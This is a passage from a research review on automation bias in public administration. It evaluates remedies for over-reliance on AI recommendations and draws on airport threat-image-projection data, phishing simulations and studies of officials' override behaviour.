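| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 1.44 |

The catch rates are low because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer unaided. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, though people took about 30 seconds longer when the AI was wrong. Sources might have helped more if more people had used them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link.

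Explanations can look successful in an office that measures only accuracy. At these rates, if the AI had been wrong on 5% of questions instead of half, explanations would have raised people's overall accuracy from 65% to 75%, even though people caught fewer errors with them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied when explanations help by having people solve mazes with simulated AI advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 people only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Following a route already drawn through a maze, for example, is easier than finding one. In an asylum office, a caseworker can quickly check the claim that pages 12 and 31 of a transcript give different dates for an arrest. But checking the claim that an account "lacks detail" requires reading the whole transcript, so that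 explanation saves no effort and may simply sound convincing.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this account. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

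Experiments in 2025 and 2026 mostly confirmed that showing people an AI's written reasoning is risky. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), the reasoning made tutors and members of the public more likely to over-rely on wrong suggestions. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct explanations gave them no significant benefit. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that persuasive explanations can keep trust in wrong answers nearly as high as trust in right ones.

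Showing people the original evidence seems safer than showing them AI explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers faster when they had either an AI explanation or passages from the source document than when they had the document alone. They relied on the AI more with explanations and less with passages. But when an answer was a list or a summary, they were slightly less accurate with either aid than with only the full document. An office that adds page references to case summaries should therefore test whether reviewers still notice what the summaries leave out.

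Some experiments can't show whether a remedy reduced over-reliance. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that 48 people making parole decisions agreed with an AI 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them. The difference could easily be due to chance. Even a large drop would not have shown that over-reliance fell, because the measure combined agreement with right and wrong advice.

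### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a procedure so that people have to think before they can accept advice, usually by recording their own decision first. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) discusses an experiment in which advice influenced doctors' diagnoses whether it was attributed to an AI or a human. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet formed a view, rather than because they deferred to the AI.

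Using cognitive forcing with AI advice goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The experiment compared three forcing designs with two kinds of explanation and with no AI, as 199 people made decisions about nutrition. Forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

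Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the West Point study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, cadets gave their own answers first but still switched to some of the AI's wrong answers.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* shows how much over-reliance can remain on hard questions. About 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, then saw advice that was wrong half the time and answered again. The researchers changed how the advice appeared for some participants. The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

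| How the advice appeared | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 56% | 34% |
| The same, with the answer implied but not stated | 37% | 42% |
| The same, with doubtful words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| The same, with a reminder to verify it | 44% | 29% |

Implying the answer is a form of forcing, because people have to work out what the advice recommends. It clearly reduced over-reliance here, and the rise in under-reliance could be due to chance. Under-reliance rose more clearly in a second task, estimating the number of objects in a picture. When people had to do the last step of the AI's calculation themselves, the share who moved their estimates towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%.

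Forcing also takes time. If asylum caseworkers had to read the transcript and reach a view before seeing the summary, they would probably lose most of the time the summary saves. When *Adjust for Trust* showed people an explanation, it made them wait 15 seconds before deciding. That would add only about four hours to 1,000 cases, but a reviewer can wait 15 seconds without checking anything. An office could instead require reviewers to decide before seeing the tool's output on a random sample of cases. This would limit the added time and let the office keep measuring how often the tool changes people's minds.

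### Warnings

Warnings take almost no effort to add, but general warnings had the weakest and most mixed results in Blanchard and colleagues' review. One trial in the review, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), found that the standard warning did not change how far medical students followed diagnostic advice.

The reminder in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* seems to have done better, since both over-reliance and under-reliance were lower with it. It was also the only remedy in that study to significantly improve the balance between good and bad reliance. But this was the only significant result (p = 0.04) among 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, and one result like that could easily arise by chance.

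*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples by deciding which of two cell colours was more common. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same type. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

| Experiment | Warning | Errors without warning | Errors with warning | Errors without AI |
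|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 29% | 13% | Not tested |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 30% | 17% | Not tested |
| 3 (243 people) | Same as in experiment 2 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

Another group in the first experiment was told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is a more reassuring way to give the same information. This group's own error rate was 20%, which was not statistically significantly different from that of the group told "20% wrong".

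The third experiment is the most informative because it repeated the second and added a group that worked without the AI. This time the warning barely helped, and people with the AI made about eight times as many errors as people without it. A benefits office that relied on such a warning could still have a serious problem.

Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and asked everyone to classify more samples. People who had received the warning got 15% of the relevant samples wrong. Those who had used the AI without the warning got 24% wrong, and those who had never had the AI got 6% wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning stopped people from carrying the AI's bias into their own decisions. But the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant, so the evidence for this is weak.

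In the first experiment, the warnings did not noticeably reduce accuracy on samples where the AI was right. People could classify most of these samples correctly at a glance, so this result is weak evidence about under-reliance in harder work. Warnings may also lose their effect with repetition. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* raises the problem of alarm fatigue, in which people who see many unnecessary warnings learn to ignore them.

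### Descriptions of known failures

A more specific warning describes the cases in which a tool tends to fail, so reviewers can concentrate on those instead of being equally suspicious of all its advice. If a red team found that an asylum tool often merges two similar events into one, caseworkers could count the detentions in the transcript whenever a summary mentioned a detention.

Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising. Their main evidence is a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which descriptions of an AI's behaviour helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. They contrast this study with later trials of general warnings, which tell people that errors are possible but not where to look.

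None of the 18 studies compared error-prone subjects with safer ones in the same experiment, so researchers can't yet say whether people check more carefully because they know a subject is risky. A list of known failures may make reviewers less alert to failures not on it, and the list goes out of date when the supplier changes the model.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and a screen can colour the words that had a low probability. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, words appeared in red if their probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%.

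Highlighting reduced over-reliance on the logic questions from 56% to 38%, but under-reliance rose from 34% to 48%. That increase was not statistically significant, but in the estimating task, the share of people who almost completely adopted good advice also fell, from 47% to 30%. On the logic questions, people who saw the highlighting gained more confidence when they wrongly relied on or wrongly ignored the AI than when they made the right choice.

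One likely reason for these mixed results is that a low probability can reflect an unusual choice of words as well as a doubtful fact. Highlighting also can't mark omissions. If a summary leaves out a second detention, there are no words about it to colour.

### Questions about the reviewer's reasoning

A reflection machine is software that questions a person's reasoning, for example by asking what evidence supports a decision. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues for reflection machines and for showing people "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a recommendation.

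Jovchevski and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person knows about that evidence and follows the system anyway. A caseworker who never opens the transcript needs a reason to open it, while one who has read about the second detention and still trusts the summary needs to explain why the summary should outweigh the transcript. The argument is philosophical, and they do not report a trial.

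Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a related idea with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no extra questions.

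People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. However, neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions, so this comparison does not show that the questions helped.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, may have accidentally counted wrong judgements as right. It puts the odds of a correct judgement with the questions about assumptions at less than half the odds without questions, so the questions appear to have done harm. But it also finds that people judged the faulty drafts more accurately than the sound ones, which is the opposite of the raw results. A counting error would explain both findings, and would mean that the analysis supports the questions about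 assumptions.

Participants found the two sets of questions most helpful together, but the combination did not make them significantly more accurate. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people disliked the designs that worked best. An office therefore shouldn't choose a remedy by asking staff which one they prefer, although it does need one they will keep using.

### Training

The evidence that training reduces over-reliance is weak. The training in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* seems to have done more harm than good. In the trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, planted errors lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a course on AI. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them from the errors.

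The field experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests that practice with feedback may work better than general lessons about AI. A benefits agency could give reviewers practice cases based on its own tool's past errors and tell them how they did. The cases would also have to include plenty of correct recommendations, or reviewers might learn to reject everything.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. It recommends training people to recognise fatigue and rotating them between tasks. These recommendations are based on earlier research, and the paper does not test them.

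### How to retest a remedy

Suppose the benefits office in the earlier worked example, where reviewers caught 60% of planted errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10%, wants to give reviewers a list of the tool's known failures to check before accepting a recommendation. To find out whether the list works, testers should give it to a random half of the reviewers and compare the two groups' results. If they gave it to everyone and compared results before and after, they might credit the list with improvements that came from practice or from knowing that the office plants errors.

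The retest needs new errors, because reviewers may remember the old ones. It should include some errors of the kinds on the list and some of other kinds. If reviewers catch more of the listed kinds but fewer of the others, the list has only shifted their attention.

Testers also need enough reviewers. With eight wrong recommendations each and the same intra-reviewer correlation as before, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75% requires:

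2.8² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² × 1.7 ≈ 253 decisions per group

That is 32 reviewers in each group, or 64 in all. An office that split 30 reviewers into two groups of 15 could reliably detect only a rise of about 21 points or more.

Suppose the larger test finds that the list raises the catch rate to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 14%. Sensitivity (d′) rises from 1.53 to 1.75, so reviewers have become both more suspicious and better at telling good advice from bad. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 live cases, in which 5% of the tool's advice is wrong.

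| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 12.5 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 95 | 133 |

The list prevents 7.5 accepted errors but causes 38 additional wrongful overrides, so it is worth using only if an accepted error does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful override. If the list also adds two minutes to each case, each extra error caught takes about four and a half hours of staff time.

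Testers should again log which documents reviewers open, which can show why a remedy falls short. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, attempts to check, successful checks and reliance separately. If reviewers never opened the relevant document, the list did not prompt them to check it. If they opened it and missed the contradiction, they may need page references. If they found the contradiction and still accepted the recommendation, the office should ask whether they feel free to overrule the tool.

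Testing remedies on the office's own staff also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies with no sign of automation bias, and all four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers with little stake in the task. A remedy that helps inattentive online workers may therefore do little for experienced officials, who may make different mistakes.

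Finally, the office should repeat the test after several months of normal use, with another set of new errors and without reminding anyone of the list. Vicente and Matute tested people's unaided decisions immediately after the AI-assisted ones, and the typical participant in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* finished in under ten minutes, so neither study can show whether a remedy lasts. The comparison group can't receive the list until the repeat test is over. If managers don't want to wait that long to give everyone the list, they can introduce it team by team in random order and compare teams that have used it for months with teams that have just received it and teams that are still waiting.

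## Planted tests during live work: evidence from airport screening

Airports have been planting known targets in live work for about 25 years. Screeners search X-ray images of passengers' bags for weapons and explosives. Threat image projection (TIP) software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was fictional. A message also appears if the screener misses a fictional item. The software records every response, and managers track each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional items detected (called the catch rate for reviewers).

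TIP avoids the main danger of a reliance drill, which is that a missed error may harm someone. The planted bomb is fictional, so missing it lets nothing dangerous through, and a screener who spots it looks at the same bag again without the fake image.

In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and factory inspectors (quoted in Schwaninger and Wales, *One year later*). By June 2000, the Federal Aviation Administration was bringing threat image projection (TIP) to US airport checkpoints (Route Fifty, *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, 2000). European Union rules now require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

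### Why people miss rare targets

Real bombs and guns hardly ever appear in baggage, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did. Students classifying blood cells showed the same effect in the experiment that Epping and colleagues examined.

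*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one. This threshold (the criterion, c) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity, d′) did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, so the true shift may be smaller. Professional screeners and radiologists were not reliably less affected than novices. When targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

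Suppose the reviewers in the earlier worked example keep a d′ of 1.53, but their criterion rises from 0.51 to 1.0 in live work, where 5% of recommendations are wrong. Their catch rate falls from 60% to 41% and their false-alarm rate from 10% to 4%. In 1,000 cases, they accept about 30 wrong recommendations instead of 20, but override only 37 correct ones instead of 95. They make fewer mistakes in total, so the shift does more harm than good only if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about six times as bad as overriding a correct one. That is easily true of a missed bomb, but may or may not be true of a wrong benefits decision.

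### How planted targets change the search

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

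The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were one letter, students got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because students looked first at the shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. An office that plants only wrong dates may therefore teach its reviewers to check dates without making them better at noticing missing documents.

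Planted targets helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. Feedback can also make people less willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. TIP sends no message when a screener correctly passes an ordinary bag. An office copying it should tell reviewers which planted errors they caught or missed, but not confirm every routine acceptance.

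Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but false alarms were so easy to avoid in their task that students hardly ever raised one. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no better than having two people check each image.

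### Four years of data from one airport

Planted items can also measure performance, provided the scores are consistent and bear some relation to how well screeners detect real threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this, covers 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software added a fictional item to 2.9% of cabin bags.

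The researchers first measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. They split each screener's planted images into two comparable halves and checked how closely the two scores agreed. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 0.9. Once most screeners detected nearly everything, their scores bunched near the top, which made the screeners harder to tell apart. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

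Nobody knows how much of the rise in scores came from better screening. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but screeners may have learned to recognise the rest.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. The odds of finding it were nearly half again as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score, which corresponds to a rise from 79% to about 85%.

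This is good evidence that TIP scores reflect how well screeners detect threats, with two qualifications. The scores included images from up to six months after each covert test as well as before it, so the study shows an association rather than strictly a prediction. The airport's data also had no usable false-alarm rate, so some screeners may have done better on both measures by flagging more bags.

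### How many planted errors it takes to judge one reviewer

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer:

r(k) = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of a single item and r(k) is the reliability of a test with k items. Its predictions closely matched the airport data. Working backwards from a reliability of 0.7 at 100 images gives the reliability of one image:

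r₁ = 0.7 / (100 − 99 × 0.7) ≈ 0.023

In the benefits office, each reviewer saw eight planted errors. If those errors were as informative as the airport's images, the reliability of one reviewer's score would be:

r(8) = 8 × 0.023 / (1 + 7 × 0.023) ≈ 0.16

So about 84% of the variation between reviewers' scores would be due to chance. If all 30 reviewers were equally good, each with a 60% chance of catching any error, about five would still catch three or fewer of their eight errors, and about three would catch seven or eight. A manager who sent the bottom five for retraining and praised the top three would be responding to chance.

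Applying the airport's figure to casework is an assumption. Caseworkers may differ more from one another than screeners, who have all passed the same selection, training and certification. If so, each error would be more informative about the caseworker who made it. The reliability of one item is essentially the intra-reviewer correlation, which the worked example took to be 0.1. The table compares that value with the airport's figure.

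| Planted errors per reviewer | Reliability if r₁ = 0.023 | Reliability if r₁ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 170 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Eight errors give a reliability far below that on either assumption. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already urged airports to pool plenty of data before judging any screener.

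Eight errors per reviewer are too few to judge an individual, but the combined results can still be used to judge the office's workflow. When reviewers differ little, each decision adds more to the estimate of the group's catch rate. With a correlation of 0.023 instead of 0.1, the margin of error on the office's 60% catch rate shrinks from about ±8 percentage points to ±6.7.

Waiting for more data is seldom practical. The average screener at this airport saw 345 planted images every six months. But a caseworker who decides ten cases a week, 50 weeks a year, would need almost seven years to see 100 planted errors if they appeared at the airport's rate of 2.9%.

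### Whether the planted images look real

If a planted item looks odd, people may learn to spot the oddness instead of the threat. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a sample of TIP images. The screeners rated 24% as having visible artefacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% as showing an unrealistic scenario. Overall, 34% had at least one of these faults. The share was 8% when the software had put the item in a bag and 65% when it had put the item among loose things in a tray.

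The artefacts had a fairly small effect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 of these images to 83 screeners. Items that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to detect, but they estimated that removing this fault would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

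Easy bags distorted the scores far more. When the researchers left out images of nearly empty or uncluttered bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so TIP scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

In an office, the equivalent of an easy bag is a short, tidy file where the planted contradiction stands out. Testers should also plant errors in long, muddled files. To check whether the errors are recognisable as planted, they can mix them with the tool's own past errors and ask a few experienced staff which are which. If the staff can tell, perhaps because the planted sentences don't read like the tool's usual output, testers should revise the planted errors.

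### Simulated phishing emails

Phishing simulations, the model for the reliance drill, test office workers by planting fake phishing emails in their ordinary mail. Anyone who clicks the link usually sees a page of advice. The evidence that this changes behaviour is mixed, and the best-controlled trials are discouraging.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with over 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Over eight months, staff received ten different simulated phishing emails. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training, or only an error page if they were in the control group. The training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%.

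One reason is that people ignored the training, with over half of the sessions ending within ten seconds. Those who completed interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people willing to finish an exercise may be more careful anyway. Also, only about 10% of staff fell for a typical email, so most people received no training that month.

Some emails fooled 1–2% of people and others more than 30%. An employer without a control group could appear to improve results by sending emails that are easier to spot. Likewise, a rise in the catch rate for planted errors from one quarter to the next is weak evidence of improvement unless the errors are equally hard to spot.

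*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Among about 1,300 employees of 20 organisations, susceptibility to phishing fell over a year of monthly simulations and training. But the baseline came from emails sent before the training, and nobody received the same email twice, so differences between the emails may account for some of the fall.

Some evidence suggests that failing a phishing simulation makes people more likely to fail again. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the paper estimates that clicking and then being shown an advice page raised the chance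 of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. One possible explanation is that people learn that clicking has no consequences.

The effect largely disappeared with pages that used emotional appeals or simple rules of thumb, or urged people to report suspicious emails. It was slightly larger with pages that pointed out the warning signs in the email. But each campaign paired one email with one page, so the effect of the page is hard to separate from that of the email. Even so, an office might tell a reviewer who misses an error what to do next time, such as opening the transcript at the cited page.

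The effect on morale is less clear. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 408 employees of a manufacturer straight after they responded to a simulated phishing email. Those who had clicked felt more stressed and less confident about recognising phishing than those who had reported the email, but both groups generally thought the campaign was worthwhile. The study had no measurements from before the email, so some who clicked may have been less confident to begin with. Only about 5% of those who clicked or reported took part, and the angriest may have declined.

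Critics also argue that simulations damage trust between staff and employer. CREST, a British centre for security research, notes that nobody had directly tested some of these claims, and that the harm may depend on whether employers use the results to train people or to punish them. In *Phishing your staff*, it advises employers to be open about the programme and not to punish anyone. Telling staff about the programme need not spoil the measurement. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not which bags it would use. Subject to its duties as an employer, an office can announce that it plants errors and keep only the timing and the cases secret.

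### What carries over to AI recommendations

In ordinary TIP, screeners get no automated advice that a bag is safe, so missing a gun is a lapse of attention rather than over-reliance. Checked baggage is a closer parallel. Maguire and Dunn evaluated TIP there for the US aviation regulator, alongside a scanner that detects explosives automatically, and screeners had to tell the scanner's false alarms from real threats. Inserting an image of a bomb that the scanner fails to flag would test for omission errors, much as leaving a second detention out of an asylum summary does.

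A bag either contains a gun or doesn't, but a caseworker may have to decide whether an account is credible or a disability severe enough, and two competent people can disagree. If testers plant a "wrong" judgement like this, the catch rate will partly measure how often reviewers share the testers' opinions. Live tests should stick to errors that testers can confirm from the file, such as a misstated date or an omitted document. The results then apply only to that part of the job, because a reviewer who checks every date may still defer to the tool on credibility.

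It is also unclear how far the research on rare targets applies to reading. All the experiments Caruso and colleagues analysed involved searching pictures, and Becker and colleagues explain their results by where people look. Reviewers who rarely see an error may well, for similar reasons, become less suspicious of a tool, but a benefits office would have to test this on its own files.

Live tests also make false alarms hard to count. Airport staff can settle a screener's suspicion about a real bag within minutes by opening it, but when a caseworker rejects a recommendation on an ordinary case, the office may never learn whether the rejection was right. The office could have experts check a random sample of ordinary cases in advance, then count how often caseworkers reject recommendations the experts found correct.

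Feedback can also create false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that no fictional item was present. Similarly, a caseworker who questions a summary and learns that nobody planted an error in it could drop a justified doubt. The message should say only that the case is not a test and that the reviewer still needs to resolve the problem.

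This is one reason airports still run covert tests with real items. These tests also cover bag searches and pat-downs, which TIP cannot test. The equivalent for a public body would be to submit a complete fictional application through the usual channel, testing the tool, the reviewer and any later checks together.

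## Records of officials using deployed tools

A public body that has never tested its staff with planted errors may still have evidence of how they use a tool. Its systems may log recommendations and final decisions, researchers may have recorded staff discussing cases, and the body may have disclosed its procedures to Parliament or campaigners. These records cover decisions that affect people's lives, which most experiments do not. But nobody established the right answers in advance, so it is often hard to tell a good decision from a bad one.

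### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A manager may take a low rate as proof that the tool works, while a critic may take it as proof that reviewers approve whatever they see. Either could be right, because the rate depends on three things that a log doesn't contain:

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows three imaginary offices that each handle 1,000 recommendations and override 4% of them.

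| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 35 | 20 | 8 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 5 | 20 | 32 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 200 | 34 |

Reviewers in office A catch most of the tool's errors. Those in office B catch one in ten and cause as many mistakes as they prevent, so the office would make 200 wrong decisions with or without them. Office C has an excellent tool and would make fewer mistakes if reviewers never overrode it.

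A test with planted errors can supply h and f, and the office can then estimate how often its tool is wrong:

e = (override rate − f) / (h − f)

With the 60% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier worked example, an override rate of 12.5% in live work would imply that 5% of recommendations are wrong. This estimate depends on the catch and false-alarm rates staying the same in live work. If reviewers become less suspicious there, as people do when targets are rare, the override rate might be only 6%, and the formula would give an impossible error rate of minus 8%. An office should use the formula only with rates measured under live conditions.

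High override rates are equally ambiguous. DWP, the UK's benefits department, has a tool that flags urgent messages from Universal Credit claimants. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* reports that in 2024 the tool had a precision of 15.3% (about 15 in every 100 flagged messages were urgent) and a recall of 79.7% (it flagged about 80 in every 100 urgent messages). Staff who dismissed 85% of the flags could be right every time. The roughly 20% of urgent messages that the tool did not flag are more worrying, and a log of overrides would not include them.

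An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even when the risk score and other recorded features of the case were the same. An office's override rate may therefore change because different workers were on duty.

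### Whether judges' overrides made decisions worse

Judging an override requires finding out what would have happened without it. A UK government toolkit on AI risks cites a finding that 90% of judges' overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations increased bias. The figure seems to come from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, but that study found something different.

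Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. This is a share of judges, not of overrides, and a judge whose overrides do harm on balance will still get some of them right. The figure does not measure bias. Most of the judges did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. The study gives courts more reason to find out which judges override well and what they look at, whereas the toolkit's version of the result suggests that courts should discourage overrides.

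This research is difficult because a log of overrides cannot show whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved on bail. Benefits agencies have a similar problem, since a claimant whose application they refuse may give up.

### What child-welfare workers said about risk scores

Override logs don't record officials' reasons, so *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of meetings in which teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports from 41 meetings. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score and others to work without it.

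The tool uses 460 pieces of information from past child-welfare and benefits records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and gives the child a score from 1 to 20. When the researchers collected their data, the chance of removal was below 5% for scores under 9 and reached 35% for a score of 20. The tool does not use the new report that the team is discussing.

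Caseworkers looked up the family's history, read the report and reached a view together. They opened the score only after that, though they were supposed to consider it before deciding. When the score agreed with them, they acknowledged it and moved on. When it fell in the middle of the range, they found it useless, because they had to choose between investigating and closing the report. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score had been removed from home, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score.

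They paid more attention to very high and very low scores. If such a score contradicted their view, they usually explained the disagreement away by arguing that the tool lacked context or gave too much weight to old events or to particular risks, such as a parent's drinking. In one case they closed a report despite a score of 19, because the concerns were in the past and the county had already investigated them.

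Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. Both times the team had meant to close the report, saw a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other) and decided someone should look into it. There were fewer than 207 chances for this to happen, since some of the teams never saw a score.

The researchers also tested whether reports with higher scores were more likely to lead to an investigation and found no significant association (p = 0.72). But the margin of error is wide enough that the odds of investigation could be three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Even a clear association would not have proved that scores influenced anyone, because the tool used the family's history, which the caseworkers also considered.

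### Why the caseworkers did not defer

These officials rarely followed the score, although research on automation bias might suggest that busy officials would. The procedure is a likely reason. They formed a view before they saw the score, as in the cognitive forcing experiments, and they had to defend that view to colleagues. They had learned in training that the score did not require any particular action. The tool was also new, and they knew that researchers were recording them.

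The transcripts do not show whether the caseworkers were right to disregard the score. Even at a score of 20, most children stay at home, so closing such a report is not necessarily a mistake. Some of their objections were sound, since the tool lacked the details of the new report. Others rested on guesses. The caseworkers often talked as if the tool used parents' criminal records, which it did not.

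The teams were also much more critical of scores that contradicted their own view, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched it. If a team had wrongly decided to close a report and the score was also too low, the agreement would probably have made the team more confident in its mistake. A log would record this as a recommendation followed, as it would if the team had made up its mind before looking at the score.

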